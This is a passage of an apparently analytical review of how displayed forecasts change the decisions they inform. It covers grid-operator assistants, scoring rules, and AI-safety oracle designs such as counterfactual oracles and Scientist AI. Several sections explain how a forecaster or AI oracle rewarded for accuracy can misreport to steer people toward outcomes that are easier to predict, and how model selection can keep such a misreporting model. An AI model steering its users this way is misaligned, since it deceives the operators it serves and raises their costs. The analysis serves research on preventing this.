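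The same difficulty arises when an option's label is too coarse. Marot and colleagues' 2020 design for an assistant at the French grid company RTE includes a planning example in which "do nothing" covers different situations. At 7:00 an operator sees two possible incidents, one in the first area of the grid at about 9:00 and one in the second at about 8:30. Three remedies are available for the first area but only one for the second, and the operator would have to start that one within minutes. Waiting turns out to be best in the first area, because the forecast problem has disappeared by 8:00.

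An operator who chooses "do nothing" at 7:00 could wait for the 8:00 forecast with three remedies ready, or turn to the second area and forget about the first. These carry different risks, and displaying a low number beside "do nothing" makes the operator more likely to forget the first area. Marot and colleagues also ask how the remedy in the second area would affect the first, so a forecast for one area may depend on an action missing from its list of options.

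### When the operator knows more than the system

The second condition can fail even if the operator's later behaviour never changes. The original line has a 60% risk if the operator leaves it alone and a 12% risk after rerouting. Suppose that on half of all afternoons a large factory phones the control room to say it will run an extra shift, and the forecasting system has no record of the calls. On those afternoons the risk without rerouting is 90%, and on the others it is 30%, which gives the same 60% average. Rerouting still cuts the risk by 80%, to 18% and 6%.

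Before the company introduces conditional forecasts, operators reroute on 90% of the afternoons with a call and 10% of those without. Over 1,000 afternoons, the expected counts are:

| | Rerouted | Overloads after rerouting | Left alone | Overloads when left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory called | 450 | 81 | 50 | 45 |
| No call | 50 | 3 | 450 | 135 |
| All afternoons | 500 | 84 | 500 | 180 |

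A model trained on the bottom row will show a 36% risk without rerouting and 16.8% with it. These forecasts make rerouting seem to lower the risk by 19 percentage points, but the average reduction is 48 points. If rerouting costs 30% as much as an overload, it is worthwhile, but the display makes it look too expensive.

These conditional forecasts also change once operators see them. Operators might rely on the screen and pay less attention to the phone, so that they reroute on half of the afternoons of each kind. The overload rate among the afternoons they leave alone would then rise from 36% to 60%. Although the display affects the outcome only through the choice to reroute, it changes the operators' reasons for that choice, and therefore the mix of afternoons used to calculate each forecast.

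The remedy, given in an appendix to Boeken and colleagues' paper, is to record the shared influence and condition the forecasts on it as well. If the system logs the factory's calls, it can show 90% and 18% on an afternoon with a call, and 30% and 6% on one without. Those forecasts stay correct no matter how operators use them.

A physics simulator without information about the calls would avoid the bias in a different way. It would give the right average chances of overload for the same set of afternoons, 60% without rerouting and 12% with it. An engineer who compared the 60% with the archive would find overloads on only 36% of the afternoons that operators left alone, and might well adjust the forecast even though it was right.

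GridOptions probably violates this condition in use, for a good reason. Viebahn and colleagues leave the final choice of plan to the operator partly because the operator may have information that the computation lacked. A company that wants to learn from its operators' choices therefore has to ask what they knew when they chose.

### What grid assistants assume the operator does next

Designers of power-grid assistants have adopted most of the remedy. Their tools forecast the consequences of each option and leave the choice to the operator. But each forecast extends some hours into the future, and a person or a program has to operate the simulated grid during those hours.

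In GridOptions, each option is a plan for the operator to follow, listing the grid's wiring for every hour of the next day. The label is therefore far more precise than "reroute" and already includes later switching. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach further with data from TenneT. For one heavily congested day, with about 39,000 possible wirings in each hour, its algorithm finds all 83 best trade-offs between four aims: low line loading, few open connections inside substations, little switching, and little time away from the standard wiring. About 164 million different plans achieve these trade-offs.

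The method treats the forecast injections, the power entering and leaving the grid at each point, as fixed. Given the injections and the wiring, physics determines the loading on every line, so reading the table cannot change it. But the forecasts can become wrong if somebody uses the spare capacity that the table reveals. One of TenneT's aims for GridOptions is to make maintenance easier by finding more spare capacity on the grid. If a plan shows no overloads and a planner then takes another line out of service, the forecast loadings no longer apply.

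Groeneveld and colleagues acknowledge that forecast errors can affect the plans their method recommends, and that they tested it on a single day with a simplified model of power flow. They do not discuss operators who abandon a plan halfway or make other decisions because of the plan. Their method does favor plans with little switching, partly because each switch carries a small risk that the operator will make a mistake.

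The first version used at TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans, which the company intended to update about once a month. Viebahn and colleagues chose a fixed shortlist partly to save computing time and partly because operators need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it, so a new set every day could overload them. The shortlist should also make follow-up behaviour easier to study, since operators will use the same few plans many times.

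Other assistants simulate the future with a program in the operator's place. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes one from the Austrian company enliteAI. When the assistant predicts that a line will exceed its limit, it searches for remedies and shows a ranked list, usually in under three seconds. The operator can test each remedy in a simulator before confirming one. The assistant then reads the new state of the grid and resumes monitoring.

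The search comes from a program that enliteAI trained to run a simulated grid with no human involved. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works. The program builds a tree of possible futures in which each branch is a sequence of switching actions. It chooses the next action whenever the simulated grid becomes unsafe again. While the grid is safe, an automatic routine restores the standard wiring or does nothing. The program favors the first action in the branch that keeps the grid operating longest.

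A remedy can therefore rank highly because of what the program would do later. Suppose one remedy carries a 3% risk if a follow-up action is taken promptly and 30% if it is not, while a second remedy carries 8% either way. The first is better for a program that always takes the follow-up action. Operators who take it 80% of the time face a risk of 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 30% = 8.4%, so the second remedy is slightly safer for them. The assistant reduces this danger by starting each new search from the real state of the grid, whatever the operator has done since the last one, but it cannot undo a remedy that relied on a follow-up action the operator didn't take.

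Fuxjäger and colleagues expect smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators may skip the less useful switching actions and pay power plants to change their output instead, but their simulated futures leave this behaviour out. They also tested the program's plans against forecast errors by changing the wind power in four ways. More than three-quarters of the switching actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, while a small share made it much worse. A designer could test the plans against changes in the operator's behaviour in the same way, by delaying or leaving out the second action in each plan and checking which first actions remain good.

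Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, come closer to modelling the operator. They ran a competition in which programs operated a simulated grid and could send alarms to an imagined human when they doubted their own actions. The human has an attention budget of at most three units. Each alarm uses one unit, and the budget recovers by one and a half units a day, so a program that has used it up must wait 16 hours before sending another. An alarm counts if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. It earns the most points at 35 minutes, which the organisers considered enough time for an operator to study the problem.

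The competition models the burden an alarm places on the operator, but not the operator's response. An alarm changes the budget and the score, but no simulated operator studies it or takes over to save the grid. A program can earn full marks on the alarm score, which makes up 30% of the total, either by avoiding a blackout or by announcing one at the right time and in the right area. The other 70% depends on the cost of running the grid. Each alarm also reduces the budget by the same amount whether or not it was useful, although the organisers say that useful warnings strengthen trust and irrelevant ones weaken it.

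The broader designs also learn from operators, but for other purposes. The 2025 framework for critical infrastructure by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, which covers power grids, railways and air traffic, has functions for anticipating events, collecting operators' feedback and learning from their actions. None of these is described as a forecast of how an operator will react to the display. The closest is "mirroring", in which the system shows operators patterns in their own decisions to make them aware of their biases. Such a system would already have much of the data needed to predict what they will do next. Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply the framework to GridOptions and find that the tool still needs measures of uncertainty. They also suggest letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's.

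RTE's 2020 design is similar. Marot and colleagues want the screen to show possible actions for each task, with their expected effectiveness, and want the assistant to adapt to each operator's style. They also propose a detailed report on how the grid developed after each action, because operators rarely get such feedback. They mean these reports to help operators learn, but the reports could also show when an option turned out worse than forecast because of what happened after the choice.

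*Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual proposal from the University of Hong Kong and the company OptiMax AI, calls for designers to judge an AI-supported decision only after including human responses and delays in carrying it out. This standard is reasonable, but designers still need a way to predict the human response.

A designer could fill the gap by simulating the future with a model of the operator, fitted to past behaviour, instead of the program or the perfectly followed plan. The result would depend heavily on which records the model was fitted to. In the rerouting example, a model fitted to records from before the display existed would predict that operators relax 20% of the time and would reproduce the 6.4%. Getting 9.9% would require records of operators who had seen the option marked as low-risk.

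## Theory: rewarding a predictor without letting it steer the choice

An outcome tests only the forecast for the option the operator chose, so an error in the forecast for another option can go unnoticed. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may therefore get a larger reward by giving a false forecast for one option, so that the operator chooses another that is easier to predict. The forecaster may be a person, a company that sells forecasts, or a program that developers keep because it scores well.

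A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happened. The Brier score, for example, is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best possible score is zero. If the event has probability *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

−(*p* − *f*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

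The first term is the penalty for a wrong forecast, and it is zero when *f* equals *p*. The second reflects how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when *p* is 0.5. If the forecast cannot affect the event, the forecaster cannot change the second term, so only an honest forecast gets the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. But a forecaster who can influence the event, or which event gets tested, can also improve the expected score by shrinking the second term.

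*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows how this happens with a single yes-or-no forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and any published forecast moves that chance a fifth of the way towards itself. A forecast of 70% leaves the chance unchanged, so it is correct. By Chan's formula, however, a forecast of about 76.7% gets the best expected Brier score, and it raises the real chance to 71.3%. This forecast is slightly inaccurate, but it scores better because it makes the event slightly easier to predict.

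The overload display had the same gap, since the forecast that stayed correct was 40.5% but a constant forecast of 42.9% scored better. Changing the scoring formula does not close this gap. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases where only one forecast is self-consistent and a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent.

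### The option nobody tests

Action-conditional forecasts can stop the display from changing what each option leads to, but the display still influences which option the operator picks. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* adapts an example from Othman and Sandholm. In a control-room version, an operator has two remedies for a fault. The first works 50% of the time and the second 25%. The operator uses whichever has the higher forecast, and the forecaster receives the Brier score for that remedy.

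If the forecaster is honest, the operator uses the first remedy, and the expected score is −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the first remedy and an honest 0.25 for the second, the operator uses the second, and the expected score rises to −0.25 × 0.75, or about −0.19. Over 1,000 faults, the operator would have about 250 successes instead of 500. The forecaster would still look perfectly calibrated in the records, because only the forecast for the remedy used can be checked against an outcome, and that forecast is honest.

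The same thing can happen with the overloaded line. Suppose redispatch lowers its overload risk from 60% to 12% and costs 60% as much as an overload. That is too expensive for a reduction of 48 percentage points, so an operator with honest forecasts leaves the line alone, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.24. If the forecaster instead reports a 90% risk without redispatch, the reduction looks like 78 points and the operator pays for it. The forecaster's expected score improves to about −0.11, and the system would look cautious and very accurate to an outsider, but the company's expected cost per afternoon rises by 12% of the cost of an overload.

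An ordinary model fitted to an archive does not select forecasts for their effect on operators, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a program could still end up misreporting. The program might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Misreporting could also come from how people select models. A grid company might try twenty models in live use and keep the one with the best accuracy. If one of them happens to overstate the risk of inaction, it will score −0.11 where models that report the risk accurately score −0.24, and the company will keep it. Nobody has to intend this result, and selection seems to me the most likely route in practice.

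### Why a better formula is not enough

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem extends beyond the Brier score. As Hudson explains, their theorem shows that when an operator has one forecaster and always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that the operator takes the option that is really best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so whoever rewards the forecaster does not have to state which outcomes they prefer. The logarithmic score, another standard rule, fails on the same two remedies because the misreport scores −0.56, higher than the honest forecast's −0.69.

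Boeken and colleagues prove a wider result about ordinary scoring rules, which depend only on the forecast for the action taken and on that action's outcome. No useful rule of this kind works for every way people might respond, even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. In the proof, people take the less predictable action whenever the forecasts are close to the truth, so the forecaster gains by being wrong, and the error can extend to the action they take. The result holds both when people always respond to the same forecasts in the same way and when they choose at random, with some chance of taking each action.

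Neither theorem implies that misreporting always earns a forecaster more than honesty. If the two remedies worked 90% and 75% of the time, the better one would also be the more predictable, and an honest forecaster would earn the most. The theorems also don't cover cases where the operator chooses differently, the payment depends on something else, or there is more than one forecaster.

### Making honesty pay

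The table gives the forecaster's expected reward for the two remedies under several schemes. In the random schemes, the operator chooses the remedy with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other remedy 10% of the time.

| Reward scheme | Honest forecasts | Reporting 0.2 for the better remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Brier score, random choice | −0.244 | −0.203 |
| Brier score, random choice, weighted | −0.438 | −0.528 |
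| Operator's success rate | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Estimated error only | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score minus an honest rival's | 0 | −0.09 |

Random choice alone doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. The false forecast is now tested one time in ten, but misreporting still raises the predictor's average score because the operator takes the easier remedy the other nine times. Chen and colleagues (2011) therefore divide each score by the probability of the action taken, so a test that happens one time in ten counts ten times as much. Each remedy then has the same average weight however often the operator uses it, and the predictor gets its best average score by forecasting honestly.

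Randomizing makes the operator's decisions worse. Success falls from 50% to 47.5% in the example, and a grid operator would sometimes have to let a line overload because a random draw required it. Hudson doubts that people can commit to taking a sufficiently bad action, or that they know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Making the bad action rarer does not help much, because an action with a 1% chance gets a weight of 100, which makes the scores so erratic that it takes a lot of data to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

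Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020 to reward the forecaster in proportion to how well things turn out for the operator. The forecaster then has an incentive to lead the operator to the best option. But this scheme does not directly reward accuracy. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two remedies lead to the same choice as forecasts of 0.5 and 0.25, so they earn the same reward. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small bonus for the accuracy of the forecast for the chosen action. The bonus has to be smaller than the gap in value between any two options, or the forecaster might steer the operator towards a worse option to earn it. So the company must know a lower limit for that gap in advance.

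Payment by results also requires the company to put a number on everything it cares about, including overloads, redispatch costs and worn switches. A large grid company could probably do this better than most organisations, because it already prices many of these things. Assigning numbers is much harder when the outcomes include human lives or the operator's own preferences.

A different approach is to charge the forecaster only for error and not for unpredictability. In the formula for the expected Brier score, this means keeping the first term and removing the second. Nobody knows *p*, but the company can estimate it from repeated cases. If an action with forecast *f* has been followed by the event in a share *r* of *n* cases, the charge is

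(*r* − *f*)² − *r*(1 − *r*) / (*n* − 1)

The subtraction allows for chance, since even a correct forecast will usually differ a little from the observed share. Suppose the operator uses the second remedy 20 times and it works 6 times. Then *r* is 0.3, and a forecast of 0.25 leads to a charge of 0.0025 − 0.0111, or about −0.009. A single charge can be negative, but the charges for a correct forecast average zero. Boeken and colleagues prove that the method gives the right incentive whenever there are at least two cases per action, the minimum the formula needs. They have tested it on synthetic data.

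The table shows the limit of this method. The honest forecaster and the one who misreports both expect a charge of zero, because each one's forecast for the remedy that the operator uses is correct. The method removes the reason to lie, but also any penalty for lying about an option that nobody uses. It also needs several comparable cases under the same forecasts, and conditions on a power grid are seldom the same from one afternoon to another.

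Chan suggests a flat fee combined with audits that are more likely to catch larger misreports. With a flat fee, any fine makes exact honesty the best policy, but if the pay also depends on an accuracy score, no fine is large enough to do so, except for a few special probabilities. Chan notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm, and that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one. Grid companies are better placed than most to handle these problems, because they can simulate the unused option afterwards and reject a model whose forecasts fail the check.

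All these schemes assume that the forecaster cares only about the reward. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is too high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier's solution is a payment that, added to the forecaster's private benefit from each decision, gives the same total as a proper scoring rule. The mayor has to know the size of that benefit, although a rough estimate still limits how far the forecaster will misreport. This problem is easier than the one the two remedies address, because the mayor's choice does not affect the rain. A company that sold overload forecasts and also owned power plants would have the same kind of stake as the forecaster, because its plants would earn money from redispatch.

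### Competing forecasters

Hudson keeps the accuracy score and adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the other's, so the rewards always sum to zero. Steering the operator towards a more predictable option raises both scores equally and leaves their rewards unchanged, so a forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than the other.

The operator also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, the operator believes the more favourable forecast for each option and then picks the best option. Suppose both forecasters report 0.2 for the better remedy, so the operator uses the worse one and both rewards are zero. This shared lie is unstable, because either forecaster can switch to an honest 0.5, which makes the operator use the better remedy, and expect to gain 0.09 at the other's expense. Exaggeration fails too, because a forecaster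 who reports 0.6 for the worse remedy gets it chosen and then loses to a rival who reported 0.25.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing only their own report, the operator takes the best option and both forecasts for it are honest. Among scoring rules that don't favor any particular outcome, action or forecaster, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. The operator doesn't have to take bad actions at random or assign numerical values to outcomes. To handle a long list of options, the forecasters can compare one half of the list with the other, then repeat with the winning half. The roughly 39,000 possible grid wirings mentioned earlier would take 16 rounds.

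Forecasts for options the operator does not take are still only loosely constrained. Under a rule from Hudson, the operator always chooses an option on which the forecasters disagree. This makes honesty strictly best in forecasts for the untaken options too, but even the slightest noise in the reports makes the choice random. A less drastic alternative is to choose at random among acceptable options.

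The main theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Two real forecasters would have different data and make different mistakes, so an operator who always believed the more favourable forecast would tend to pick options that one of them had overrated. Hudson also proves a version in which the operator averages the two forecasts. Averaging should reduce this problem, but the proof still assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities.

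Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A program with made-up preferences stood in for the operator, and training deliberately let the model increase its reward by influencing the program's choice. Without competition, the model became very accurate about the actions the program took but much less accurate about the full set of actions, and the program's results stopped improving early. Accuracy and results both kept rising when two forecasts competed. Competition also removed the manipulation from a model that had already learned it. It worked at least as well when both forecasts came from the same network with different parts switched off at random, which made them disagree. This is some evidence that the forecasts don't have to agree perfectly, though forecasts from one network have far more in common than forecasts from two companies.

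### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

AI safety researchers had been working on a more extreme form of the problem. They worry that a very capable oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, could use its answers to manipulate people. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether people see the answer. Usually they do, but only after the system has shut the oracle down with no reward. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score. Since nobody reads the answer in the rewarded cases, it can't influence the outcome, and the oracle does best by giving the outcome expected if nobody reads it. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety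 Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, present the same argument as a diagram. With an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward. Such an oracle could forecast that a company's shares will be worthless, cause the bankruptcy and receive a perfect score. In the counterfactual design, the reward depends on a separate world in which nobody read the answer, so no path leads from the answer through the world to the reward.

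Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors don't see the forecast, a company's profit is *b*. If they do, the profit is 70% of *b* plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts hidden from investors, and its error on those fell to zero. It therefore forecasts *b*, and when investors see that forecast, the profit is 0.7*b* + 0.6*b* = 1.3*b*. A company that would have earned 6 gets a forecast of 6 and earns 7.8.

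A self-consistent forecast *x* must satisfy *x* = 0.7*b* + 0.6*x*, so *x* = 1.75*b*, or 10.5 for the same company. The counterfactual oracle will never produce this forecast, no matter how long it trains.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to this whole approach. The answer is premised on nobody reading it, so anyone who reads it knows the premise is false. Heitzig argues that if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer "describes the wrong world".

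I think how much this matters depends on the reader's question. An investor who wants to know next year's profit gets the wrong number. An operator deciding whether to act needs the risk of doing nothing, so the 60% risk of the unattended line is more useful than the self-consistent 40.5%. But an oracle that learned from afternoons when its forecast was hidden would give a figure below 60%, because operators without a forecast still run their own studies and sometimes reroute. An action-conditional forecast answers the operator's question more directly.

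Hiding answers, which means the system computes and stores a forecast but does not show it, also has practical drawbacks. If a grid company hid one forecast in twenty, it would need about 20 years to collect the 370 afternoons required for one line, though pooling many lines would shorten this. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that an automatic system must be able to check the answer, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody gives the treatment in the hidden cases. After an answer is hidden, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could predict that this would happen, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

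### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which aims to keep the incentive to steer choices out of training. It has a Predictor that estimates probabilities and a Scaffold, which is separate code that decides what to release. Training pushes the Predictor towards the probabilities that follow, by Bayes' rule, from a fixed set of data and a neutral starting point. Developers may not reward, rank or select versions of the Predictor according to what happens after people read its answers. They may use records of those consequences only as ordinary observations in a larger dataset for a new training run. A grid company that followed this rule could not choose a model for its live accuracy, which was how the inflated 90% risk forecast stayed in use.

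Heitzig's objection to unread answers does not apply to this design. The Scaffold can ask the Predictor what will happen if people read a particular number. Bengio and colleagues call a forecast *q* performatively consistent if

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(*Q̃* = *q*))

Here *Q* is the Predictor's probability for the event *y* in the situation *x*, and do(*Q̃* = *q*) means that the system releases *q* as its answer. The right-hand side is the Predictor's estimate of the response function. For the operator who reroutes in proportion to the displayed risk, an accurate Predictor would return 31.2% for a display of 60% and 40.5% for a display of 40.5%. The Scaffold could then release 40.5%.

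If several forecasts are consistent, the Scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. If none is consistent, it can release the one with the smallest mismatch. The choice of criteria matters a lot for the operator who reroutes only above 50%. If the display shows exactly 50%, the operator doesn't reroute and the risk is 60%, a mismatch of 10 points. If it shows any higher number, the operator reroutes and the risk is 12%, a mismatch of more than 38 points. Choosing the smallest mismatch therefore leads to five times as many overloads as showing a number just above 50%, while choosing by predicted harm would mean showing the less accurate number.

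The Scaffold also checks whether releasing an answer would make a specified harm much more likely than withholding it would, and withholds the answer if so. This treats withholding as the safe default. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis. A control room waiting for an overload warning is one such case.

The best argument for the design is that a predictor can steer events even when its forecasts are perfectly accurate. In an example from the paper, a marker moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the displayed forecast as long as that forecast lies between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in this range is correct. A predictor could bring the marker to a target by showing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of it and 25% whenever it is to the right, and no accuracy check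 would catch this. Bengio and colleagues require that training treat equally likely futures alike. They show that a predictor with this symmetry can't steer the marker to a target on one side of the centre, though it could still steer the marker to the centre itself.

The design remains a specification. Its main theorem is that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if dangerous Predictors are rare among those with a similar training error and training does not favour them. The paper argues for both conditions but does not establish either for a real system. It also gives requirements for turning ordinary text into the labelled statements the Predictor would train on, but no finished method.

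For a decision-support system, I think a more immediate difficulty is that the Predictor has to learn how people respond to its answers from data collected before they saw them. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes. A model could learn from these that displaying a prediction changes behaviour, but probably not how often the operators of a particular grid will stop watching a line marked as low-risk.

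### Several correct answers

Heitzig worries less about a forecast's influence, which is why people ask for one, than about the oracle's freedom to choose between forecasts. Suppose a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announces 0.1, her chance of success becomes 0.1, and the same holds for 0.8 and 0.9. The 0.8 forecast is unstable, because near it a small change in the announcement causes a larger change in her chance of success. Her question gives the oracle no basis for choosing among these forecasts, yet its choice determines how likely she is to succeed.

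Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion. The rule starts with the probability of success if the oracle gives no answer. It then adds the probability that would result from announcing that number, then the results of announcing each possible selection from the numbers so far, and continues until nothing new appears. The answer is the smallest set *C* that satisfies

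*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }

where *f*(*C*′) is the probability of the event after the oracle announces *C*′. Readers may narrow the set down however they like, and the result of acting on the narrower set still lies within *C*. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest set exists. Unlike the 1954 argument for single forecasts, it does not require people to respond continuously, though the procedure may need extra steps to reach the set.

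The rule therefore gives an answer even for the operator with a threshold, for whom no single number is correct. Suppose this operator reroutes only when shown a set whose highest number exceeds 50%. The risk is 60% with no forecast, 12% if 60% is announced, and 60% again if 12% is announced. Announcing both numbers leads to a 12% risk, which is already in the set, so the set is complete. An action-conditional display would show the same two numbers, but would label each with the action that leads to it.

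In the startup example, Heitzig assumes that the chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer, and that wide ranges unsettle people and pull the outcome back towards 0.4. The smallest set then covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered points up to 0.40. It contains the pessimistic answer but neither of the optimistic ones, because reactions that start from 0.4 drift down towards 0.1. A more even-handed version of the rule starts with all three self-consistent numbers and reports everything from 0.10 to 0.90, from which the founder would learn very little. Heitzig leaves open which version is better and calls it a real modelling decision, so the designer still has some of the discretion that the oracle has lost.

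Heitzig presents the method as a complement to Scientist AI, and it could serve as one of the Scaffold's audited rules, although the Scaffold releases one answer and Heitzig's method releases a set. The two proposals differ on whether anyone should choose between the founder's futures. A Scaffold that treats failure as a harm could announce 0.9, and the startup in this story would then probably succeed. Heitzig's rule would not favour success over failure. I would prefer the Scaffold's open choice if the designer's criteria are good and people actually inspect them. Heitzig's fixed rule is safer if the system is capable enough to exploit any room for judgement, or if nobody can agree on what counts as harm.

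For overload warnings, the disagreement matters less. When a higher forecast always leads to a lower risk, the response function slopes downwards and can cross the diagonal only once, so there is never more than one self-consistent number. Reporting a set can even be worse than reporting a single number here. For the operator who reroutes in proportion to the displayed risk, the version of Heitzig's rule that reports a range would give 31% to 60%, if the operator reacts to a range as to some number inside it, although only 40.5% would be correct. Self-fulfilling forecasts, by contrast, can have several correct answers at once.

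Heitzig supports the method with proofs and a calculation about an invented founder. The method requires an estimate of how people would react to every set the oracle might announce. Heitzig leaves open how to get this estimate when we can observe only the outcome that follows the answer the oracle actually gave. Bengio and colleagues' Predictor requires the same kind of estimate for each single number it might announce. Neither paper measures how human readers respond.

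## Experiments: how people choose when shown predictions and explanations

An ideal experiment for measuring the response function for a power line would show trained operators a range of forecasts, count how many reroute power at each one, and check how often the line overloads. None of the experiments below does all of that, and most used volunteers recruited online. Depending on the experiment, people saw a prediction about themselves, a recommendation, reasons for a recommendation, or a list of possible actions.

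### A prediction about the person's own choice

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado tested whether people choose differently merely because they believe an AI has predicted their choice. They ran four online studies with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. In the main game, participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had already predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and was empty if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants knew these rules but not the prediction, and they knew that nothing they did could change the contents.

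Taking both boxes therefore always pays a dollar more. Yet in Study 1, 41 of 100 people gave up the sure dollar when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 who believed a random wheel had decided what went into Box B. The gap was wider among the 601 people in Study 2, where 45% and 42% of the two AI groups took only Box B, against 15.3% of both random groups. One AI group had first chatted with a bot about their purchases and their attitude to luck, but the chat made no detectable difference.

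Across both studies, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that 3.39 times as many people gave it up. The share who did was 15 percentage points higher with the AI in Study 1 and about 28 points higher in Study 2. No AI had predicted anything in either study, so the label alone produced the effect.

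One explanation is that people treat their own choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability *p*, someone who reasons this way expects 3*p* dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − *p*) dollars from both boxes, so Box B alone is better when *p* is above two-thirds. The AI groups in Study 2 estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average, though they had been told nothing about it. But people who took one box and people who took both gave similar estimates, so belief in the AI's accuracy cannot fully explain their choices. Ignorance of AI is also an unlikely explanation, since people who scored higher on AI literacy were more likely to take only Box B.

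Study 3 used written scenarios instead of boxes. In one, a company has predicted whether a job applicant will attend interviews elsewhere, and has already used that prediction to decide whether to make an offer. The effect also occurred when the prediction came from a human expert. The 303 participants gave up the extra option, such as the other interview, in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction.

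To test the effect of feedback, Study 4 had 201 participants play five rounds and showed them the prediction and the payout after each one. The AI always predicted "both" for 101 participants and "only Box B" for the other 100. The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the rounds, although the AI never changed its predictions.

The gain came from the group for whom the AI always predicted "both". Anyone in that group who took only Box B found it empty and earned nothing. More of the group took both boxes in later rounds, as the AI had predicted, and 69.4% did so in the last round. In the other group, the AI was right about half the time throughout.

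This meets Biggs's test for self-fulfilment, that a different belief would have changed the outcome, because Naito and Shirado assigned the prediction at random and the two groups' choices diverged. The prediction that people would take both boxes left Box B empty, and people learned from experience to take both. They would presumably have learned the same thing from any machine that left the box empty five times, but Study 4 had no random device for comparison. Growing faith in the AI can't explain the rise, because participants' estimates of its accuracy stayed at around 58%. The opposite prediction was not self-fulfilling, since the share taking only Box B did not rise among people for whom the AI always predicted that choice.

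In a control room, a grid display forecasts what will happen to a line, and the operator reads the forecast before choosing. In the box game, the AI predicted the participant's own choice and kept the prediction hidden until afterwards. An operator who reroutes power also changes the loading on the line, whereas participants could not change what was in the box. The odds ratio of 3.39 therefore does not indicate how many operators would reroute at a displayed risk of 60%. It might be more relevant to the "mirroring" function that Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose, in which a system shows operators patterns in their own decisions.

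### A recommendation

Decision-support systems more often give advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 283 online participants who judged whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 cases from details such as grades and tuition debts. For each one, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, then made a final choice. The AI was right in about 73% of cases.

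When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their minds 42.9% of the time. They switched in 48% of the cases where the AI was right and 34% of those where it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have achieved by copying every suggestion.

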